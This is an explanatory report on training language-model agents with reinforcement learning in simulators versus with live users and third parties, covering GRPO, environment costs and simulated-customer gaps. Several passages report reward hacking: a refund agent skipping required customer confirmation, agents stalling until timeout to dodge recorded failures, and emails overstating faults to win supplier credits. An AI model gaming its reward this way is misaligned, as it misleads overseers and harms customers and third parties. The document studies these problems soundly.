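# Training AI agents online with live users and third parties

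## Simulated, logged and live training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what happens, and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply it to language-model agents, which take many steps to finish a task and can call tools such as a database query, an email client or a web browser. Most of these agents learn in copies of software where failures harm no one. A few products, including the code editor Cursor, also learn from what happens when real people use them. Several other arrangements lie between these two, and researchers name them inconsistently.

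### A refund request as a training problem

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents. In one case, a customer of an imaginary online shop tells the agent that she wants to return a water bottle and get her $54.04 back. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading or changing the database, and a written set of rules. One rule allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

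The agent's *situation* is all the information it has at a given moment: the customer's messages so far, the shop's rules, and the results of any tools it has already called. Researchers call this the state, or the history when they mean the whole sequence of events. It is always partial, because the agent can only see what is in the order database by querying it and can only find out what the customer wants by asking her.

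An *action* is the agent's next message or tool call. The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The shop's returns policy, by contrast, is part of the situation. We write the model's policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. After the customer's opening message, a half-trained policy might give a probability of 0.6 to looking up her account, 0.3 to asking for an order number and 0.1 to issuing the refund straight away.

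An *attempt* is one run at a task from start to finish, which papers call a rollout or a trajectory. In older reinforcement learning for language models, the model received one prompt, wrote one response, and the attempt ended, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes. An agent's attempt runs over many steps, and each action changes what the agent sees next.

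Training also needs a *reward*, which is the number that training is meant to raise, and a *grader*, which is the program, model or person that produces that number. Yao and colleagues' grader is a program that compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent told the customer the figures she asked for. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. They point out that an agent can still score 1 if it returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm, although the shop's rules require confirmation. *Reward hacking* occurs when training leads a model to exploit a gap like this, raising its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

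The next step is the *update*. Suppose the agent attempts the same refund eight times and gets it right three times, for an average reward of 0.375. One common method, GRPO, subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so each success counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Other methods need only one attempt. Each saved version of the weights is a *checkpoint*.

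Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the formula behind this family of methods, for the simple case of one action per situation:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, R for the reward and J for the average reward. The left side is the direction to change the weights to increase J. The right side is an average over situations and actions, which can be estimated from samples by taking the change in weights that would make each action more likely, multiplying it by the reward that action earned, and averaging the results. This estimate is correct only if the actions came from the policy with weights θ, and a single update changes those weights.

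Data is *on-policy* if the version of the agent being updated produced it, and *off-policy* if another version did. Some methods tolerate slightly old data by reweighting each action according to how much more or less likely the new version is to take it than the old one was. This correction becomes less reliable the more the two versions differ.

Training relies on *exploration*, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. If a policy always looks up the account first, it produces no data on whether asking for the order number works better. In a copy of the shop, an unjustified refund only adds a data point, but with a real customer it also costs the shop $54.04.

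### Three questions to ask of any setup

Training arrangements differ in where the tasks come from, which version of the model produced the attempts, and who bears the consequences of a bad action. These can vary independently, and considering each one separately clears up most confusion about the arrangements.

AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), an account of a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the company Trajectory, distinguishes the source of the tasks from the source of the attempts. Requests from real customers can match actual use perfectly even when the recorded answers come from last year's model, and a current model can produce fresh answers to invented requests that no customer would make.

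Whether training affects people is a separate question, because a model can make fresh attempts at real tasks without affecting anyone. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, drew prompts from a public collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Their model wrote new responses, and another model scored them. The people who had typed the prompts never saw those responses, so they could not have been misled by them. If the same model were answering customers, its responses could affect them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn while interacting with people, and notes that the risk of harming someone, burdening them or driving them away limits how much such a system can explore.

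### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the tasks come from | Which version produced the attempts | Who bears a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated training | Developers, who write or generate them, sometimes from real cases | Usually the current one | Nobody outside |
| Logged training | Past use | Earlier versions, other models or human staff | Nobody new; any harm happened when the log was made |
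| Batch-online training | Present use | The checkpoint now serving users | Live users, the operator and third parties |
| Immediate learning | Present use | The current version, or one very close to it | The same people, with less time to check each change |

**Simulated training** takes place in a *simulated environment*, a resettable copy of software, data and sometimes people, where an agent's actions affect nobody outside it. For the refund agent, this means a copy of the order database and a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a current example built on a successor to the test by Yao and colleagues. It has 80 retail training tasks and a simulated user, and the reward is again a pass-or-fail check of the database.

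In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), one language model simulates both the user and the output of every tool the agent calls. The argument for this is that an agent learning to use a weather service needs practice in picking the right tool, passing the right city and date, and reading the answer correctly, which it can get without knowing the true weather in Seattle.

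**Logged training**, technically called offline reinforcement learning, uses a fixed set of stored interactions and takes no new actions. The shop might train a new model on 50,000 old refund conversations, some handled by staff and some by an earlier model. If nobody at the shop ever offered a partial refund, the log cannot show how customers would have reacted to one. Two related terms can cause confusion, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both explain. An "off-policy" method can learn from another policy's data, but many such methods also collect new data as they train. "Batch" sometimes means a fixed log and sometimes one that keeps growing.

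**Batch-online training** closes that gap by going back to users. The shop deploys a checkpoint and keeps its weights fixed for a day while it serves customers. It then updates the model on that day's conversations, tests the result, replaces the old checkpoint and starts again. Work on recommender systems calls this growing-batch learning. *MBCAL* (2019) describes it as alternating between serving users with a frozen policy and using the collected data to update version k to version k+1. The process often starts from a log. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual sequence, in which the first policy is trained on logs from the system it will replace, and each later policy is trained on logs from the policy before it.

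A *live user* is a person who uses the product for their own purposes while the interaction is used for training. Live users make it possible to train on a *user-derived reward*, computed from what people do or say after the agent acts. The refund agent might gain reward when a customer confirms that the problem is solved, and lose it if she writes again the next morning to complain.

Such a system can be more or less live, and *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) offers a way to measure this by counting deployments. If developers deploy I data-collecting policies in turn and gather B interactions with each, they collect I × B interactions in total. Fifty thousand refund conversations could come from one deployment, which is logged training, or from fifty deployments of a thousand conversations each. Both produce the same amount of data,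 but the second exposes customers to fifty versions of the agent, each with its own costs and risks.

**Immediate learning** updates the model after every interaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source demonstration for code completion. The editor plug-in reports a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected after ten seconds without a Tab or after some other edit. It sends each report immediately to update the model.

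*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training personal assistants while they are in use. The model answers the next request while a separate model scores its previous reply and a training program updates the weights. New weights reach the serving model only at set boundaries, so nobody interacts with a half-updated policy. Language-model developers have a reason to update in batches instead, because updating a large model is expensive, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes in passing. Malde calls current work "pseudo-continual" because data arrives continuously through use, but the updates still happen in separate batches, followed by a fresh upload of the model.

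Developers can train one agent in several of these ways. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "offline-to-online" learning as a separate category, in which developers train a policy on a log, deploy it, and then fine-tune it on what it encounters in deployment. A refund agent might well start in a simulator, continue on old conversations, and then learn from live customers.

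### What papers mean by "online"

Most papers on online training involve no users, and the training they describe can happen inside one data centre. In much of machine learning, "online" means only that the model's attempts are freshly generated. Lanchantin and colleagues define it by s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Training is online when s = 1, semi-online when s = 5, 10 or 100, and offline when the generating model never changes after the start.

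Research on agents broadens the meaning of "online" in another way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an environment as online if it responds to the agent's actions. This includes WebArena, a set of working imitation websites built for testing. Even papers about learning from deployment may not use deployment in their experiments. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which a model improves from the experience it gathers with users, but tests it on two text-based puzzle games. Wang and colleagues also used simulated users in their experiments.

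Only a narrower meaning of *online training* matters to a customer waiting on a refund. In this sense, the current model serves real users, their interactions update it, the updated model replaces it, and the cycle repeats. This includes both batch-online training and immediate learning, but not training in a simulator, even one that generates fresh attempts every second.

### Practices that resemble online training

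An A/B test also puts models in front of real customers and measures the results. The shop sends half its refund requests to checkpoint A and half to checkpoint B, then keeps the one that draws fewer complaints. The test doesn't train either model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues use an A/B test alongside their training cycle to measure the effect of the training.

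The distinction is a little less clear in what Gazi and colleagues call adaptive experiments, where the share of people sent to each option changes as results come in. The rule for assigning customers learns, but the weights of A and B stay the same.

Paid raters are another source of human reactions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes "iterated online RLHF", in which crowdworkers compare responses from the latest model, and their comparisons are used to improve the grader that trains the next model. The paper notes that this use of "online" is unconventional, because each round trains a new model instead of continuing with the old one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes similar work in weekly rounds and refers to the models as "deployed" to crowdworkers.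 The cycle closely resembles batch-online training, but raters have no personal stake in the answers they judge, unlike a customer asking about a refund.

An agent can appear to learn while its weights stay the same. It might keep a file of notes ("customers who mention a gift usually lack the order number") and read the file before each conversation. Deleting the file restores the old behaviour. The method of Dong and colleagues combines note-taking with training. The model first extracts written lessons from its past attempts. Later, the developers change its weights through *self-distillation*, in which they train the model, without the notes, to match the predictions it makes when it has them.

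### People and organisations outside the conversation

So far the refund has involved only a customer and a shop. If the bottle leaked, the agent might also email the supplier to claim a credit for faulty stock, and someone there would read the message, check the batch and decide whether to pay. If the customer wanted a replacement that the shop no longer carries, the agent might order one from another retailer's website, and that retailer would reserve the item, charge a card and send a parcel.

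The supplier and the retailer are *third parties*, meaning people or organisations that the agent's actions affect but that are not its users. They did not choose the product and may not know that they are dealing with an AI system, or that it is in training. Their behaviour can still shape the model. If the reward counts credits obtained, and emails that overstate the fault obtain more credits, an update will make such emails more likely. Exploration also affects them, because the agent tries different ways to claim a credit by sending them different emails.

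In a simulated environment, the supplier is another language model, the website is a local copy, and a reset returns both to their starting state. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, formalise the contrast by modelling a deployed agent's world as a single growing history of actions and observations, with no operation that returns the agent to an earlier point. The shop can cancel the order or apologise to the supplier, but doing so only adds events to that history, and the retailer may already have packed the parcel.

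## Why most agents are trained in simulated environments

Developers train agents in simulated environments partly to protect outsiders. Simulation also lets them restart a task at will, run thousands of copies of it at once and grade the results with a program. A business that trains an agent with its own customers instead of a simulator loses most of these advantages.

### What a simulator gives the trainer

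Resetting a simulated shop lets every attempt start with the same orders and the same request. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes OpenEnv, an open-source interface for building such environments, through which the training program starts an episode, submits actions and receives results. With a real customer, the agent can't start over, because she remembers the first conversation. If it has already refused her a refund, she will be annoyed and expect another refusal when it tries again.

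A transcript doesn't solve this, since it records only her reaction to what the agent actually said. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) calls the missing property replayability.

Copies of a simulator can also run side by side. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 at once. Developers need this capacity because their agents attempt each task many times. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes this for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing and running code. A shop that trains an agent on 300 live refund requests a day gets only 300 attempts a day, each on a different case, and has to wait while the customers type.

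When an agent stops working on a task in AppWorld, small programs called unit tests quickly check the state of the apps. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the share of tests passed as the reward, so an attempt that passes four out of five tests scores 0.8. This works because the people who wrote the task also defined a correct result. Nobody has done that for a real customer's request, and the customer may leave without saying whether she got what she wanted.

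Simulated results are also easier to compare. To test whether checkpoint 13 improves on checkpoint 12, a developer can run both on the same tasks with the same starting data. Scores will still vary a little, because language models choose their words partly at random, but the orders and prices stay the same. If checkpoint 13 instead serves real customers in the week after Christmas, its results will partly reflect the large number of people returning gifts.

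Developers can also set the difficulty of a simulated task, for example by changing its wording, which real customers choose for themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in Calendar Gym, a simulated scheduling system, success fell from about 90% to about 40% when tasks described calendars in ordinary language instead of giving their exact identifiers.

Finally, a failure in a simulator wastes only computing time, while a failure in the shop might mean that a customer with a leaking bottle gives up and leaves. Tim Lupo runs Deeptune, which builds imitation office software for agents to practise on, and he has compared the software to a flight simulator (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

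### Scoring attempts against one another

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) relies directly on the ability to restart a task from the same point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, PPO, that needs less computing power. Both methods have to account for differences in task difficulty. Success on an easy refund shows little about the agent's actions, since almost anything would have worked. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of attempts at the same task.

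For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i, which is its weight in the update, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average.

Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts and succeeds twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

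With a single reward at the end, every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent greets the customer politely and then refunds the wrong item, both the greeting and the mistake get −0.58. Training on many attempts corrects this. Polite greetings occur in successful and failed attempts alike, so their advantages roughly cancel, while refunding the wrong item occurs only in failed attempts and is consistently discouraged.

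Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. As *sGPO* (2026) shows, a lone success in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, because tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves produce larger advantages than other tasks. Some versions of the method skip the division. Another version, leave-one-out, compares each attempt with the average of the others. With two successes in eight attempts, it gives each success about +0.86 and each failure about −0.29.

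None of these versions can learn from a single attempt. The average reward is then just that attempt's reward, so subtracting it leaves zero whether the agent succeeded or failed, and leave-one-out has no other attempts to compare it with. Larger groups have the same problem if every attempt earns the same reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that changing the formula doesn't help, because any average of the group's rewards will equal each of them.

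A real customer makes her request once, so her group contains a single attempt. The shop could group eight different customers together, but the average would then mix easy and hard requests, and the agent would get credit for getting an easy request. Some methods replace the group comparison, but they need extra models or give less certain estimates.

GRPO has worked very well on tasks a model can restart as often as needed, such as maths questions, which don't change when the model gets them wrong. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on problems with checkable answers. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They say the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power.

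### How many failures a success costs

An agent learns from a hard task only if it occasionally solves it. In early 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several wanted the agent to pass each task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

At a 3% pass rate, 64 attempts produce about 2 successes and 62 failures. About one group of 64 in seven contains no successes, so the agent learns nothing from it. In general, an agent with pass rate p fails (1 − p)/p times, on average, for each success.

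*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robots, gives a formula for the number of attempts needed, on average, to get one useful group, meaning a group that contains at least one success and one failure:

G / (1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ)

The terms pᴳ and (1 − p)ᴳ are the probabilities that all G attempts succeed and that all G fail. For groups of eight, the formula gives these results:

| Pass rate | Failures per success | Attempts per useful group | Failures per useful group |
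|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 37 | 36 |
| 10% | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 24 | 1 |

The failures in the first row would be unacceptable in a real shop. Even with the larger group of 64, 62 customers would get the wrong refund or none. If staff need ten minutes to correct each mistake, that is over ten hours of work for one task in one round of training.

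A sensible shop wouldn't release an agent that fails 97% of the time, but it might release one that succeeds 95% of the time. Getting a useful group from that agent would involve only about one failure. However, it would take 24 attempts, all on the same task, because most groups would contain only successes. A good reason to do the early training in a simulator is that the agent makes most of its mistakes there, and customers meet it only once mistakes have become rare.

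Developers can reduce the waste by choosing tasks and group sizes carefully. *sGPO* suggests groups of about 1/p attempts, or 33 at a 3% pass rate, which yields one success on average, but more than a third of such groups would contain no successes by chance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with more tasks on which every attempt failed performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation is expected, since a weaker model will fail more tasks anyway.

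Long tasks require more computation for each result. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, an agent may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. At a 3% pass rate, the average falls to about 0.19 bits because most results are expected failures.

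Estimates of the computing cost vary widely. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, or $7.50 per attempt. A group of 64 attempts then costs $480, and using the task five times brings the total to $2,400. They were projecting costs a year ahead, and they used the price a developer charges customers, which is higher than the developer's own computing cost. The company that published the estimate sells environments and was arguing that its customers should spend more on them. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, guessed $0.10 to $1 per long attempt on a hard coding task. At these rates, 62 failures would cost between about $6 and $465, which a developer can afford, and failures in a simulated environment don't affect users or third parties.

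### What simulated environments cost to build

Somebody has to write the tasks and build the software they run in. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task, meaning an instruction and a grader, at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a complex software engineering task costs $20,000. Contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. A customer who wants exclusive use pays about four to five times as much.

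Kourabi and Patel report that imitation websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train an agent that uses a browser. A convincing copy of a complex product costs more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of Slack, the workplace messaging service. A developer can spread these sums over hundreds of tasks and reuse the copy for later models. Over 200 tasks, the imitation website adds $100 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

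The main economic attraction of training on live customers is that they supply the tasks and the environment for free. The drawback is that the agent's failures happen in real use. A company with a product can also turn its users' requests into simulated tasks, as Barber and Denain note Cursor could do.

The interviewees described quality control, not money, as the main constraint on the supply of environments. They could find experts to write tasks, but found it hard to manage them, to stop them from handing the work to a language model, and to check the results. They worried most about reward hacking, and said that a grader usually needs many revisions before it stops rewarding shortcuts. One researcher complained that many people use AI to throw together buggy imitation websites that are useless for training.

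Feng describes two training runs affected by bugs. In one, network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail. The reward didn't depend on length, but the agent's responses became steadily shorter because each extra call was another chance to hit a fault and score zero. In the other, the training program discarded any attempt that ran out of time, so an agent stuck on a difficult problem could avoid a recorded failure by making many slow calls until time ran out. Developers can find and fix such bugs only if someone reads the attempts.

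The market has grown quickly since those interviews. In February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The same week, Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade tasks, bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves" (Riley).

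Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The company took in $614 million in the first half of the year and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor also sells other kinds of training data, so these figures overstate the market for environments, but they show how much of the work people still do by hand.

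It's much less clear what the developers of the largest models spend on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions a year, with growth of three to five times expected into 2026. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it had no obvious reason to make the market look small. Both sums are modest next to OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which Barber and Denain put at about $19 billion.

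### Tasks that developers can check and replay

Some tasks are hard to simulate however much a developer spends. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this will hold agents back. He thinks that a model can learn a task only if it is "grindable", meaning that many copies of the agent can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that always restarts in the same state. Developers often say that being able to check the result is enough, but Patel argues that today's models learn very inefficiently and need a great many attempts to work out which of their actions affected the result.

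Coding meets both conditions. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, ask an agent to fix the same bug in each copy, and run the project's own tests on the results. Developers can also produce such tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and kept only those that made at least one failing test pass without making any passing test fail. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that code is well designed, but a program can check the result in moments.

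In computer use, an agent operates a website or an application as a person would. Its work is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item is in the basket, but harder to replay. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them, so the developer has to build a copy. Dwarkesh Patel gives this as a reason why computer use has, in his view, progressed slowly compared with coding. He also points out that models see less visual material in pretraining and that video quickly fills their context window, so the slow progress can't all be attributed to the difficulty of replay. He expects progress to speed up once models can write accurate copies themselves. If so, the obstacle in computer use is the cost of building simulators, which companies like Deeptune are already being paid to build.

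In sales, the result is fairly clear because the buyer either signs or doesn't, although it may take weeks to find out. But nobody can restart a call with a real buyer to try another opening, and the pitches a buyer has already heard affect how they respond to the next one. A language model playing the buyer can be reset, but the agent then learns to sell to a language model, which may not react as people do.

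Litigation is even harder to learn from live, because a verdict may take years and depends on the judge, the witnesses and the other side's lawyers as well as the agent. Nobody can run the same trial 64 times, and no client would agree to lose so that an agent could learn. Some parts of the job can be simulated. For example, an agent can draft the same motion (a formal request to the court) 64 times while a grader scores each draft against criteria written by lawyers. A high score shows that a draft meets those criteria, but not whether it would persuade a judge.

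The usual reply is that agents don't need to practise every job. A model trained on millions of tasks in thousands of environments may learn general skills, such as recovering from errors and keeping to a plan for weeks, that carry over to sales calls and courtrooms. Dwarkesh Patel accepts that this is an open question. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some carry-over but also "fundamental limitations", though his company benefits if customers believe each new job needs its own environment.

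The argument also depends on current training methods. Group comparison needs replay, but reinforcement learning in general does not, and a method that learned more from each attempt would need fewer copies and restarts. Dwarkesh Patel draws the same conclusion and wants models to learn from the work they already do. He estimates that 30–50% of a large developer's computing power goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model.

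## Where simulation departs from real use

An agent trained in a simulated shop learns how the simulation behaves, and some of what it learns fails in the real shop because the software breaks in other ways, customers want other things, records never reset, or people react differently from the model that simulated them. Developers can fix several of these mismatches without involving customers, so the case for live training depends on the error that remains after those fixes.

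### Software that always works

A simulated shop can leave out problems that occur in a real one, such as the payment service timing out or a colleague cancelling an order while the agent is still talking to the customer. *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of how well agents use what they remember from past conversations, lists both omissions among its limitations. Its simulated apps support selected operations and errors, but they never go down, and no other user changes anything during a task.

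Developers can add such failures if they know roughly how often the real ones occur. In the training run Feng described, faults in about 10% of tool calls led an agent to make fewer calls. If the shop's real services fail once in a thousand calls, an agent with that habit will skip useful checks.

### Tasks nobody asks for

Developers tend to write long, exact instructions for simulated tasks so that a program can grade the result. Real requests are shorter and vaguer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding tests with CursorBench, an internal test that the company built from its engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median task description has 390 characters in CursorBench and between 1,185 and 3,055 in the public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code in CursorBench, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of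 bug fixes.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third tries had succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with server logs, ignore several unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a program that converts the code to an older form of the language. The comparison shows how much a public test can differ from one company's daily work, though Cursor's engineers are not typical customers, and someone building a first website will ask for different things.

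The refund agent has the same problem if every simulated customer gives an order number, names the item and asks for a refund to the original card. It gets no practice with a customer who writes "the bottle's leaking, what can you do?", when it must find out which bottle she means and whether she wants a refund or a replacement.

### Environments that reset when real ones don't

Resetting after each task makes attempts comparable, but it also removes the half-finished changes, outdated notes and mistakes that an agent in real use has to deal with from its own earlier work. Some effects of that work also lie outside any machine the developer controls. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), on training agents to operate phones, notes that a complete reset of a phone takes several minutes and still cannot take back a social media post. Its training system therefore returns to the home screen after each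 attempt, leaves files and clipboard contents in place, and does a full reset only periodically.

Romain Froger and colleagues tested how agents perform without being reset between tasks in *No Reset* (2026), a paper under review for the ICLR 2027 conference. According to Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), they turned two existing tests, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, into sequences of tasks. Conversation history, memory and files carried over from each task to the next, and agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable. Training agents on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task outside their training. Voss gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a shop can't estimate from this account how much reliability it would lose.

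Other work suggests that the effect depends on the quality of the work the agent has left in its environment. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) studies long data-analysis tasks, in which an agent builds up tables and code over many requests. The experimenters reset the environment once, partway through, and compared accuracy on the remaining requests with that of an agent that kept everything. The reset raised accuracy where the accumulated work was poor and lowered it where the work was good. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on and relied more on what they had already built, which may make early errors harder to catch.

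Carried-over work can also help agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents sequences of research tasks, with and without resets. Each agent, on average, reached good solutions sooner when it kept its files and notes. The effect on the quality of the final results varied widely by agent and kind of task.

A simulator can reproduce much of this, since developers don't have to reset it after each request. They can let the refund agent work through fifty requests in the same simulated shop, save the resulting state, and start 64 attempts at the fifty-first request from that saved copy. This keeps the group comparison that GRPO needs. Robotics researchers also have to choose when to reset physical objects. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compares several reset rules, including tidying the scene only when the robot could not recover by itself and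 training the robot to do the tidying as an extra task.

### Why the user is the hardest part to copy

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs, and a good container behaves almost exactly like the original. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding agent Composer, say that this makes coding much easier to simulate than robotics. But real use also involves the programmer who directs Composer, whom they consider the hardest part of its environment to model.

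A developer can copy a program by copying its code and data, which together determine what it will do, but nobody can copy a programmer's intentions, her patience, or her memory of why the project has two login pages. A simulated user has to infer these from a short task description. A real programmer also changes her mind when she sees the result, so a faithful simulation would need to predict her reaction to work that doesn't exist yet. Jackson and colleagues argue that any model of her adds errors of its own.

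### Simulated customers compared with people

Two 2026 studies measured these errors by replacing the simulated customers in τ-bench, the test with the refund task, with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults online and gave them the instructions that simulated customers normally receive. Three people separately attempted each of the 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then ran 31 language models as simulated customers on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, an overstatement of about 14 percentage points.

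The transcripts suggest why. The table compares GPT-4o, playing the customer, with the human participants. The last column shows how closely their rates overlap, calculated from these rounded figures with the researchers' formula, 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H) × 100, where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. A score of 100 means the rates are identical.

| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People | Overlap |
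|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers without being asked. When the agent got stuck, they tended to politely suggest an alternative, whereas people were more likely to complain. An agent dealing with simulated customers therefore had to ask for less information and handle less anger.

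Zhou and colleagues combined six such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-5, for example, scored 72.4, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did worse than the leading general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with those four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following their assigned roles.

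The scores from τ-bench's program also differed from people's judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants aren't always the better judges, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules. But an agent that learns only from the program's score will miss much of what people care about.

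Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They ran 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most of their nine groups, and used GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. To measure how far the simulator was off, they took the difference between human and simulated success at each level and averaged the sizes of the differences:

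error = Σ wᵢ · |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Errors in opposite directions like these partly cancel in an average, so overall success with Americans was 45.2%, not far below the 50% that the even spread of tasks implies for the simulator.

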